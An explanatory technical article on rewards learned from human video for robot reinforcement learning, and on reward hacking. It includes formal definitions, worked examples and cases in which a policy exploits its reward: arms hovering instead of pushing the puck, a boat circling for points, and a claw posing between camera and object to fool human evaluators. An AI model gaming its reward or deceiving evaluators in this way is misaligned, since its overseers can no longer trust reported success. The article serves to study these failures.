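# Reward functions learned from human video and how optimizers exploit them

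## How a video becomes a reward, and what counts as exploiting it

A reward function learned from human video is a program that takes in camera images of a robot at work and scores them against recordings of people doing the same task. Engineers use this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a machine acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number. They have usually written the reward formula by hand, which is simple for chess (a point for a win) but laborious for folding a shirt. Footage of people folding shirts is easy to find. Learning a reward from video is risky because a robot can often raise its score without doing the task, and engineers can't tell from the score alone that this has happened.

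Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck onto a mark painted on a table, and someone has filmed twenty people doing it by hand.

At each time step $t$ the camera delivers an image and the arm makes a small movement. The learned rule that turns the image into a movement is the policy, written $\pi$. After the movement the robot receives a reward $r_t$. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, with later rewards usually counting a little less:

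$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. Pucks slide unpredictably and policies may include some randomness, so the same policy gets a different return each time. Its value, $J(\pi)$, is its average return. The optimizer is the procedure that changes behaviour to raise that value. It may be a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy over thousands of attempts, or a search that compares many possible movements and carries out the best-scoring one. Either way, it uses only the reward, so anything the engineer had in mind but left out of the reward has no influence on the result.

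In a simulator, the reward can be exact. The program tracks the puck's position, so the reward can be minus the distance from the puck to the mark. A reward computed from the actual state of the objects is called a ground-truth reward. On a real table, the robot isn't given those coordinates, so it uses a learned reward instead, which is a score that a trained model computes from the camera images. Task success is separate from both rewards. It is whether the puck ended up on the mark, and somebody has to measure it without using the learned reward.

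### From frames to a score

A video of a hand pushing a puck contains only images. It doesn't record the forces or joint angles involved, so the robot has no actions to copy. It also has no rewards marking one frame as better than another, so any score has to be derived from the frames themselves.

Comparing frames pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure progress on a task, because a human hand and a steel gripper differ in thousands of pixels, while a puck on the mark and a puck two centimetres short of it differ in a few dozen. The difference in body, motion and appearance between the person in the video and the robot is called the embodiment gap. To reduce its effect, researchers usually pass each image through a network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compare images by the distance between their embeddings. They hope that images of the same stage of the task will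 have similar embeddings, whether they show a person or a robot.

This field uses three main kinds of score. Some methods, such as time-contrastive networks, train an embedding on the order of frames and reward the robot for matching the video's progress. Others measure how far the current image is from a goal image, a picture of the finished task. A third group rewards the robot for high video likelihood, the probability that a video prediction model assigns to the next frame given the frames before it.

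*Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) describes an early system, simpler than any of these, for making a simulated robot face look happy or surprised. It used videos of humans making those expressions. The system collapsed each video into a single picture of its motion, with brighter pixels where movement was more recent, and did the same with the robot's own movements so far. A fixed, hand-designed procedure then described each picture by the directions of its local edges. If $D$ is the distance between the two descriptions, the reward is $e^{-D}$, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. The face had thirteen actions for moving its eyebrows and mouth, and each attempt lasted ten steps.

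Training settled on a stable behaviour for surprise and nearly did for happiness. Edwards and colleagues noted that the reward could not show whether the expression was right, so they looked at the faces. The happy face had stretched its mouth sideways and the surprised face had raised its eyebrows. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement by eye on two expressions. They also noted that because $e^{-D}$ never drops to zero, an agent collects reward at every step even while performing incorrectly, and so gains by prolonging an attempt. They capped the number of steps and left the problem for later work.

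### Exploitation, being stuck, and doing it another way

Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when optimization raises the learned reward through behaviour that does not accomplish the task. Suppose the puck robot's score climbs from 0.3 to 0.9 during training, but the puck has not moved and the gripper is hovering over the mark, where the hands in the videos end up. Showing that the robot is exploiting the reward requires measuring both the score and the puck's position.

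If the score had stayed at 0.3 while the arm twitched in a corner, the robot would have been stuck rather than exploiting the reward. The optimizer would have failed to raise the score, and the reward itself might be good. This matters because more training or better exploration can help a stuck robot but will only entrench an exploit. An arm that pushes the puck halfway and earns a middling score has made real progress. Suspicion is warranted when the score keeps rising but the puck goes no further.

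A robot that flicks the puck onto the mark with the side of its gripper has succeeded, even though nobody in the videos did that. If the reward scores it lower because the motion doesn't look like a human push, that is the opposite kind of error.

Strange behaviour is a poor guide to whether an optimizer is exploiting its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, includes two examples. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that players learn never to make so far from the edge of the board. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and scored on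 average 20 percent above human players without finishing the race. Neither case involved a reward learned from video; the boat's reward was the game's own points. Both behaviours looked absurd to people who knew the games, and telling the discovery from the exploit requires a separate check on whether AlphaGo won and whether the boat finished the race.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Let $J_1$ be the value of a policy under one reward function, say the learned one, and $J_2$ its value under another, say the ground truth. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

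$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are hackable if some change in behaviour increases the first reward but decreases the second, and unhackable if no such change exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is actually worth more. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, so leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes harmless.

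The proxy stops being harmless once the robot may act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen (true value 1, proxy value 0) with one that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads (true value ½, proxy value ½). The proxy ranks the second robot higher, although its true value is lower. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly by chance, two reward functions can be unhackable only in two unhelpful cases, when one of them is constant and so gives every policy the same value, or when both already rank all policies identically.

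The argument is short for policies that can toss a coin at the start of an attempt and remember the result. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ play the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, its value rises steadily under both rewards. Any policy $\pi$ therefore ties with the mixture at $\lambda = \alpha$ under the first reward and with the mixture at $\lambda = \beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the mixture halfway between them beats $\pi$ under the first reward and loses to it under the second, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all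 policies the same way. Policies without memory need a different proof, which uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state-action pair.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies avoids it. For any reward and any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a second reward that is unhackable with the first but neither constant nor equivalent to it.

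This theorem is less relevant to robotics than it first appears. Hackable means that a bad change of behaviour exists, but an optimizer may never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings with hand-built proxies. The definition also counts policies with a low score and high true value, which an optimizer maximizing the score is unlikely to reach. Finally, the theorem applies to finite sets of states and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, whereas a robot arm moves continuously and a video score may depend on many frames at once.

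The definition is also too lenient for robots in one respect. If a gripper goes from idling to hovering over the mark, the learned reward rises and the ground-truth reward stays the same. Because the ground-truth reward does not fall, this change does not make the pair of reward functions hackable. It is still exploitation, because the robot has learned to collect reward without moving the puck.

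### Why a gap between score and task is to be expected

The theorem shows that misranked behaviour nearly always exists, but it does not show how easily an optimizer can reach it. There are reasons to think that reaching it is often easy when the reward is learned from video.

A single video is consistent with several goals. All twenty recordings end with the puck on the mark, but also with a hand beside the mark, the mark partly hidden, and an arm stretched across the table. A model that has learned to detect any one of these features will score every recording correctly. Recording twenty more people at the same table would not help, because the features would still occur together. Moving the mark between recordings rules out some wrong goals, such as "puck near the left edge", but the hand still ends up beside the mark.

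Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* counts the possible ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of sorting them into "yes" and "no". Any realistic set of examples is consistent with an immense number of these sortings, and which one a network learns depends on how it generalizes. The count overstates the problem, because networks tend to favour some regularities over others rather than picking a sorting at random. But the regularities they favour may not be the intended ones. In an image of a person pushing a puck, for example, the arm takes up far more room than the puck, so a network might sort images by the arm instead.

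The other reason is that footage of successes never shows near misses, such as the puck stopping two centimetres short or sliding across the mark and off the table. The model still scores these outcomes, and the score may well be high because a near miss matches a success in almost every pixel. A failed attempt with a high score is a false positive. A few false positives would do little harm if the robot's attempts were a random sample, but the optimizer keeps whatever scores well over thousands of attempts. If a false positive is easier to reach than real success, as hovering is much easier than pushing, the robot can learn to produce it consistently.

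### Smiley faces and a claw

People argued about this problem before anyone could build such a reward. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to ensure that machines far more intelligent than humans would be safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as their values. Today we would call this a reward learned from observing people and then frozen.

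Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the proposal in a draft of a book chapter later published as Yudkowsky (2008). He asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If so, a superintelligence with that reward might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists, answered that by then machines would recognize expressions more accurately than humans do and would not mistake smileys for smiles. The next day, Yudkowsky (2006) replied under the same subject line that this missed the point. He argued that while the machine is weak it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gives it one labeled "not a smile", and by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

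Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the smiley scenario contradictory because it requires a machine that can control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is trivial and that the hard part is sorting them the way people want. In a later email, Hibbard dropped the hard-wiring and argued that a machine that kept learning, with human agreement as its reward for sorting correctly, would sort as the human consensus does. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because a machine can fake signs of agreement too. Years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that he had made a different mistake, because the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument and now considered it moot.

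For a robot trained on video, Yudkowsky has the stronger argument. The charge of contradiction is a good objection to a single mind that both plans and judges, but the puck robot's scoring network and optimizer are separate programs, so a stronger optimizer doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. Hibbard was right that even a modest network can learn to separate smileys from faces once it has examples of both, but it is hard to know which examples to supply before the optimizer finds them.

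The second case has happened in simulation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, that replaces the hand-written reward with human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, gives the technical account. The method used no human demonstrations. A person watched two short clips of the simulated agent's own behaviour and chose the better one. A model learned the reward that best explained these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the agent on that reward while the person compared new clips. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

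On a grasping task, a robot trained with this method learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators who saw only that camera's view approved, the reward model learned from their approval, and the policy learned to repeat the pose. Even a reward model that reproduced their judgements faithfully would have led to the same outcome, because the judgements were wrong. Depth was hard to judge from a single camera angle. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators see how far away the object was. A puck robot with one camera could exploit its reward in the same way whenever its arm can come between the camera and the mark.

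## Rewards from embeddings trained on the order of frames

The time of each frame in a video is known, so a network can learn to tell earlier frames from later ones without anyone marking frames as good or bad. If the people in the footage are getting steadily closer to finishing the task, later frames show more of it done, and the network may learn to measure progress. Whether it does depends on what it uses to tell the frames apart, because both the puck and the arm move during a push.

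### Time-contrastive networks

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an embedding on events that two people filmed at once with smartphones, one keeping a steady view of the task and the other walking around it. Training uses three frames at a time. The anchor is a frame from one phone, say when a hand has pushed the puck halfway. The positive is the frame that the other phone recorded at that same moment, from another angle and perhaps in different light. The negative comes from a different moment of the same event and often looks almost identical to the anchor. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, training pushes the network towards

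$$\|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 + m < \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2,$$

where $a$, $p$ and $n$ stand for anchor, positive and negative. The margin $m$, which Sermanet and colleagues set to 0.2, stops the network from satisfying the inequality by a hair.

The network must ignore the camera angle and background to place the anchor near the positive, but it must also detect whatever changed between two similar-looking moments to keep the anchor away from the negative. In a video of pouring, that change might be the tilt of the jug or the level in the cup. A single-view version needs only one camera, so it does not train the network to ignore the viewpoint. Its positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and its negative is more than 0.4 seconds away.

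To set a task, a person performs it once on video. Let $v_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ of that video, $w_t$ the embedding of the robot's camera image at step $t$, and $d_t$ the distance between them. The reward is

$$R_t = -a\,d_t^2 - b\sqrt{c+d_t^2}.$$

The squared term gives a strong push while the robot is far from the demonstration. The other term is Huber-style, so it behaves like plain distance except very close to zero. It keeps rewarding small corrections at short range, where the squared term is weak.

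For a worked example, take the values that Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, chose when they reran this reward: $a = 0.005$, $b = 0.02$ and $c = 0.2$. Suppose that the embedding is a single number and that four frames of the human video have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9. A robot that matches every frame gets about −0.009 per step, or −0.036 in total. At a distance of 3, the reward for a step is

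$$-0.005 \times 9 - 0.02 \times \sqrt{9.2} \approx -0.106.$$

A robot that keeps pace and then stops short, with embeddings 0, 3, 6, 6, scores a total of −0.132. A robot that finishes early, with embeddings 0, 6, 9, 9, is off by 3 at two steps and scores a total of −0.229. The robot that stopped short scores higher, even though only the other robot completed the task.

A real robot nevertheless learned to pour from this reward. The embedding's training footage consisted of about 20 minutes each of people pouring, people handling cups and bottles in other ways, such as tipping them over, and robot arms handling cups. Sermanet and colleagues found the robot clips important for matching a gripper to a hand. The demonstration was a single video of a person pouring liquid. The robot, a seven-jointed arm, then had to pour beads, starting from random movements with extra randomness in the wrist.

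After each attempt, the experimenters weighed the beads in the receiving container, out of a maximum of 189 grams. The arm made ten attempts per round of learning, and after ten rounds it consistently poured most of the beads. With a different human video, it needed twenty rounds. The arm did not learn the task using a single-view network trained on the same footage, or using features from a network trained only to classify photographs.

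In a separate test on videos of people pouring, the embedding tracked the hand much better than the result of the pour. For each frame, the researchers found the nearest frame of another video in the embedding and compared the hand-made labels of the two. The labels disagreed on whether the hand was touching the container in 7.8 percent of cases. They disagreed on whether the receiving cup held any liquid in 31.5 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for frames picked at random. This weakness matters because success in pouring depends on what reaches the cup, though the pouring robot's embedding was trained on far more footage and may have done better.

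These pours lasted about five seconds, and the original time-contrastive embedding had a different problem on longer tasks. Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, used footage of robot arms flattening towels and clothes under remote human control, which took minutes. Distances between widely separated frames were not meaningful in the original embedding. The inequality permits this, since a frame three minutes from the anchor can satisfy it while being embedded no farther away than a frame half a second from the anchor. Mandlekar and colleagues cut each video into chunks, applied one triplet loss within chunks and another between nearby chunks, and added a term that pulled final frames together. In the demonstration they plotted, the distance to the final frame was small when the towel lay nearly flat and large when the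 gripper held it in the air. They did not train a robot on this score.

### Aligning videos with each other

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) dropped the frame-by-frame schedule because they wanted one reward for agents with very different bodies, which may do the same task at different speeds and in different ways. They trained the embedding with temporal cycle consistency, a method for aligning videos of the same activity.

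Take two videos of the task and pick frame $t$ in the first. Find the frame of the second video with the closest embedding, and from there find the closest frame back in the first. If the embedding captures the stage of the task, this round trip should return to frame $t$. Picking a single closest frame is an abrupt choice that gives training nothing to adjust smoothly, so the method uses a weighted average instead. With $U_t$ for the embeddings of the first video and $V_k$ for those of the second, the outward trip lands at

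$$\tilde V = \sum_k \alpha_k V_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\|U_t-V_k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|U_t-V_l\|^2}}.$$

For the return trip, each frame $k$ of the first video gets a weight $\beta_k$ in the same way, based on its distance from $\tilde V$. The expected return frame is $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$, and the loss is $(\mu - t)^2$. If the trip starts at frame 20 and returns to frame 26, the loss is 36. The loss doesn't compare frame numbers across the two videos, so one agent can take twice as long as the other.

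The reward is the closeness of the current image to $g$, the average embedding of the last frame of every video:

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the trained embedding and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. In the numerical example, $g$ is 9, so the hurrying robot, which did the task, now gets a higher total ($-90/\kappa$) than the one that stops short ($-135/\kappa$).

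Zakka and colleagues tested the reward in a two-dimensional simulation where an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone. The footage showed 1,000 successful runs by each of four simulated bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The long stick could sweep all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. The researchers trained the reward on three bodies and then used it to train the fourth. The unseen body learned in fewer attempts with this reward than with the other learned rewards they tried, including one built on a single-view time-contrastive embedding. The learned reward also did at least as well as the ground-truth reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, which stays at zero until a block arrives and so gives no guidance before then.

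In the pushing experiment, a simulated arm learned to push a puck with a reward trained only on real videos of people. It needed fewer attempts than with a simple success signal or with an earlier method that required people to pair human and robot frames. The test was fairly easy, because the policy received the coordinates of the puck and gripper directly and, as Alakuijala and colleagues point out, the human videos came from a collection made to resemble the robot's scene. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a policy on a real robot.

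All the videos used to train these rewards ended in success. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the encoder to generalize to new states an agent reaches while learning. To support this, they plot the learned reward over a few failed attempts. In one, a simulated arm runs into a drawer instead of opening it, and the learned reward gives partial credit for the approach while the true reward stays at zero. They consider this an advantage, and it does help exploration. But if the agent has trouble discovering how to open the drawer, optimization can converge on a policy that only pushes against it.

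### Where the score and the task come apart

A reward that tracks a demonstration frame by frame is fragile. In 2022, Alakuijala and colleagues retested the time-contrastive reward with a simulated arm that had to push a puck and open a drawer. They tried three human demonstrations per task, with five training runs for each, and chose videos recorded to match the robot's scene closely. Even these transferred poorly, especially for pushing. The cause was slight differences in starting position, cropping or speed, rather than an optimizer exploiting the reward.

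XIRL drops the schedule, but anything that changes steadily with time can still pass for progress. Suppose that in every puck video the arm stretches across the table at an even pace. An embedding that records how far the arm has stretched, but nothing about the puck, can satisfy the triplet inequality, since both cameras see the same stretch at the same moment and a different one later. It can also pass the cycle test, because a half-stretched arm in one video matches a half-stretched arm in the other, in both directions. A robot reaching out with an empty gripper would then earn the top score. An embedding that tracked a lengthening shadow could meet both conditions too, but it would be harder to exploit, because the arm is the only thing in the picture that the robot fully controls.

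Alakuijala and colleagues saw this behaviour with HOLD, their reward based on distance to a goal image. Without an added success signal, the simulated arm matched the gripper's position in the goal image and ignored the puck. Training on several bodies, as Zakka and colleagues did for sweeping, should make this shortcut harder, because a stick and a gripper move differently but leave the blocks in the same place.

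The embedding is also unconstrained on states that no demonstrator visited. Both losses add up errors over frames in the training videos, so changing the embedding of any other image doesn't affect them. An image of the puck on the floor could be embedded anywhere, including next to $g$. Networks tend to give similar images similar embeddings, but that doesn't help with near misses, which look much like successes. The clips of spills and tipped cups in the pouring experiment constrained the embedding for some failures. In *Visual Task Progress Estimation with Appearance Invariant Embeddings for Robot Control*, Maeda, Väätäinen and Yoshida (2020) trained a time-contrastive network on simulated scenes. They gave the need to demonstrate failed attempts as one reason for planning the movements with a conventional motion planner instead of using reinforcement learning.

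Adding failures to the footage can, however, make the learned reward worse. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, returned to the sweeping simulation, again with simulated agents in the videos. They mixed random actions into competent policies to produce 200 training demonstrations per body, with equal numbers for each count of blocks that reached the zone. They trained XIRL on three bodies and tested it on the medium stick. When XIRL was trained only on successful videos, the stick learned to sweep in all three blocks, but when it was trained on the mixed videos, the stick could not get a single block close to the zone.

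Mattson and colleagues suspect that the alignment caused the problem, since they computed the average final frame, $g$, from known successes in both cases. Cycle consistency assumes that any two videos pass through the same stages, so training moves the embedding of a failed run's last frame towards that of a successful run's last frame. This fits their plot of a failed run, where the learned reward still spikes at the end. Time-contrastive training is less prone to this problem because it takes its negatives from the same recording as the positive and never has to match the end of a spill to the end of a pour.

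Sorting the videos by quality and aligning them only within each group recovered much of the performance, as did training a reward on 5,000 pairwise preferences in the manner of Christiano and colleagues. Both methods still fell short of XIRL trained on successes alone. The labels for both came from the ground-truth reward, so neither result shows how well real human judgements would do. Accuracy at ordering pairs would have been a poor way to screen these rewards in advance. On held-out runs, the collapsed reward put 75 percent of pairs in the right order and the reward trained on sorted groups only 71 percent, yet the second led to far better performance on the task.

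### Predicting the time between frames

More recent work predicts elapsed time directly. TimeRewarder, which appeared in 2025, is a good example. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to look at two frames of a video and estimate how far apart they are, as a signed fraction of its length. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}.$$

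In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 30 counts as +0.1, and going from frame 30 back to frame 20 counts as −0.1. Training favours pairs of frames that are close together, because the robot's reward at each step is the network's estimate for two consecutive camera images. The robot gains reward when it advances the task and loses reward when it undoes its work.

Treating time as progress can be justified by considering an agent that loses one point per step until it finishes. Its highest possible total from any state is minus the fewest steps needed to finish. If the demonstrator takes the shortest route, the time remaining in the video equals that number of steps. The equality fails if the demonstrator pauses or wanders, or if an image doesn't reveal the state of the task.

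The main experiments used footage of simulated robots, with 100 videos for each of ten tasks in Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation problems. With the learned reward plus a bonus for true success, robots reached nearly perfect success on nine of the ten tasks within 200,000 steps. On nine tasks they also did better than with Meta-World's own hand-written reward. Without the reversed pairs, performance fell sharply on two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp, because the network scored failed grasps too highly. In a single example that Liu and colleagues chose to show, a robot arm fails to open a window, making the right motion in mid-air. Two older rewards, including the goal-image method VIP, wrongly rewarded this attempt, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only on meaningful contact. A reversed video still contains only states that the demonstrator passed through,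 so it can teach the network that pulling the puck back is bad but not that knocking it off the table is bad.

There is less evidence on human video. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues filmed 20 human demonstrations and added one video of the simulated robot. Success rates were low with the human videos alone or the robot video alone, but much higher with both. When 100 robot videos were already available, adding the human ones sped up learning only slightly.

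The success bonus matters even more. When Liu and colleagues removed it and trained on the Meta-World tasks with the learned reward alone, the robots had no successes in 200,000 steps, although by the end they were completing parts of the task. The robots may have been learning slowly, or the reward may stop guiding them before the task is done. A success rate of zero is consistent with either explanation. Liu and colleagues also report strong results on a cube-pushing task in another simulator, but they describe that setup both as identical to the main experiments and as based purely on the learned rewards, so it is unclear whether it included the bonus.

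The weakness Liu and colleagues acknowledge most openly is back-and-forth motion. Suppose a robot reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts something inside and pulls its hand back. The hand passes through the same position twice, once with four steps to go and once with one. If the two images look the same, the network's best estimate is the average, 2.5. Just after the robot places the object, two steps remain. When it correctly withdraws its hand, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5, so the robot seems to be moving backwards. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames instead of one, so that it can distinguish reaching from withdrawing, and they leave such tasks to future models with memory.

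Work from 2026 also tries to train the scoring network to recognize setbacks. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) observes that the assumption that progress increases with time holds for successful demonstrations. Several of the methods it covers therefore train on progress labels that can decrease. One repeats or reverses stretches of video, another learns from preferences around retries that people have marked, and a third simulates failures and recoveries, which can include states that never appear in a reversed success. The older problem remains when training uses only expert videos. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) rewards an agent when a vision-language model's inferred order for its frames matches their actual order, and it lists among its limitations that the scorer can give high rewards to behaviour that makes no progress.

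## Rewards from distance to a goal image

XIRL measures progress towards the average last frame of its training videos, so every new task needs its own collection of videos. An engineer can instead photograph the finished task and reward the robot for making its camera image more like this goal image. One trained model can then score many tasks, because only the goal image changes. The main difficulty is choosing how to measure the similarity between the two images.

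### Comparing pixels

The simplest measure needs no training. It subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and rewards the robot for making the total difference small. Suppose the puck robot's arm covers 5,000 pixels and the puck covers 100. If both are in the wrong place, 10,200 pixels differ from the goal image, because each object creates a difference both where it is and where it should be. Putting the arm in the right place corrects 10,000 of them, about 98 percent, without moving the puck. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to the puck's progress. On a plain table, a puck halfway to the mark differs from the goal image in as many pixels as a puck still at the start, so the robot gets no extra reward for the first half of the push.

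To show the problem in simulation, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, kept a robot arm still, placed an object at different points on the table, and plotted each image's pixel distance from a fixed goal image. The distance was small near the object's goal position, but it also dipped where the arm hid the object from the camera. On a real robot, a planner using pixel distance opened a drawer in five out of ten attempts and closed it in none. With a distance learned from 1,000 recordings of robot movement, and no human video, the planner opened the drawer eight times and closed it seven times.

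### HOLD measures distance in time

HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances) measures the distance from the current image $s$ to the goal image $g$ by estimating how many time steps an expert would need to get from one to the other, instead of comparing their pixels. Two images that look almost alike can therefore be far apart if the expert would need many steps between them.

Alakuijala and colleagues trained HOLD on Something-Something v2, a crowd-sourced collection of 220,847 clips of people handling objects they had at home, of which 168,913 form the training set. The clips last about four seconds, and most come from handheld cameras. They cover 174 kinds of action, such as moving one thing closer to another. Training HOLD used no robot footage and did not require action labels, although one of its networks had been pretrained to classify the actions in these same clips.

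HOLD has two versions. HOLD-R uses regression: a network $d_\theta$ receives two images from a clip and predicts how many frames separate them. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\delta}\big(d_\theta(s_t,\,s_{t+\delta})-\delta\big)^2 .$$

Any later frame in a clip can serve as the goal, so given frames 10 and 40, the network should predict a distance of 30 frames. HOLD-C instead trains an embedding $f$ with the single-view time-contrastive method, but on all the actions mixed together, and defines the distance as $\|f(s)-f(g)\|$.

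The embedding is easier to train, because predicting exact times is difficult and sensitive to noise. However, its distance between two images is the same in both directions. Knocking a cup off a table takes a moment, but putting it back takes much longer. Only the regression network can predict a different time for each direction, because it receives the two images in order.

People and robots also work at different speeds, so the predicted times may be wrong for the robot. Alakuijala and colleagues argue that this need not matter, because mainly the ranking of states by distance from the goal has to carry over, and that ranking stays the same if the robot takes twice as long over everything. At each step the robot receives the negative of the distance as its reward, scaled down so that it does not outweigh a separate reward for success.

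### What the simulated arms learned

These experiments used only simulated robot arms, trained by reinforcement learning from camera images. In most runs, Alakuijala and colleagues added a sparse success reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The simulator computes this reward from the objects' actual positions.

On the pushing task, HOLD-C combined with the success reward needed 80,000 steps to reach a level of performance that the success reward alone reached after 800,000. With HOLD-C alone, the arm failed in the way described earlier, quickly matching the gripper's position in the goal image and ignoring the puck.

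Opening a drawer takes two movements, getting the gripper into the handle and then pulling. With a single goal image of the open drawer, the arm again only moved to match its position in the image. The researchers then split the task by adding an intermediate goal image. Once the distance to that image had stayed below 1 for three steps, the reward switched to the final image. With this change and the success reward, HOLD-C reached its final performance in 150,000 steps. The success reward alone had not reached that level after 2.75 million, so the speed-up was at least 18-fold. HOLD-R with the two images and no success reward did about as well as the success reward alone. Some of the improvement depended on the engineer, who had to know where to divide the task and supply an image of that point.

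Closing a drawer, pushing a cup forward and turning a faucet were much easier tasks. The arm learned each of them in 12,000 to 18,000 steps with HOLD and the success reward together. The gain over the success reward alone was modest, but there was little room for improvement, since the arm learned only slightly faster even with a reward that used the objects' true positions. The arm also learned to close the drawer from HOLD's distance alone, in about 22,000 steps.

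The geometry of the task is a more likely explanation for HOLD's success at closing drawers than how often people in the clips did it. The collection contains 62 clips of people closing drawers and 67 of people opening them, yet HOLD failed at opening. If the goal image shows the gripper where the front of the drawer ends up, the arm can hardly get there without pushing the drawer shut, so matching the arm's position accomplishes the task. This doesn't work for every drawer. In the experiments of Tian and colleagues, matching the arm's position did not close the real drawer, and pixel distance failed every time.

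Pushing a puck towards the camera, on the other hand, was almost new to the model. The closest matches Alakuijala and colleagues found were three clips of someone moving a "cap" towards the camera. One shows a baseball cap dragged along a surface, and the other two show a bottle cap held up to the lens. Unfamiliarity may have made the puck harder to track, but it can't be the whole explanation, because drawer opening failed in the same way.

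### Why the arm counts for so much

Alakuijala and colleagues adopt Tian and colleagues' explanation that a network trained to predict time will rely on the parts of a scene that the robot controls directly, because those parts predict elapsed time best.

In a ten-step video, for example, a hand moves one centimetre per step towards the mark, approaching the puck for the first five steps and pushing it for the last five. The number of steps remaining is always ten minus the number of centimetres the hand has moved, so a network can predict it perfectly from the hand alone. The puck's position is the same throughout the approach, so it can't distinguish those first five steps from each other. Once the network uses the hand, the puck can't reduce its error further, so nothing in training encourages the network to use the puck.

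Real footage is messier, so a trained distance will probably depend on both. Let $a$ be how far the arm is from its place in the goal image and $p$ how far the puck is from the mark, with both starting at 1, and let the learned distance be

$$d = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,p .$$

The distance starts at 1. If the arm moves into place and the puck stays where it was, then $a=0$, $p=1$ and $d=0.1$, so the robot has removed 90 percent of the distance without completing the task. A robot that gets the puck onto the mark but leaves its arm as far from the pictured position as before has $d=0.9$, which is a far worse score even though it has completed the task.

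The score is still highest when the puck is on the mark, since only then can $d$ reach zero. But once the arm is hovering in place, moving the puck there can raise the score by at most another 0.1. Backing the arm away by more than about 0.11 lowers the score by more than that, so a robot that has to get behind the puck must first make its score worse. This may also explain why a success reward helped so much. The distance reward brought the arm to the right part of the table, where it was more likely to hit the puck, and a reward of 1 for success was large enough to make pushing worthwhile.

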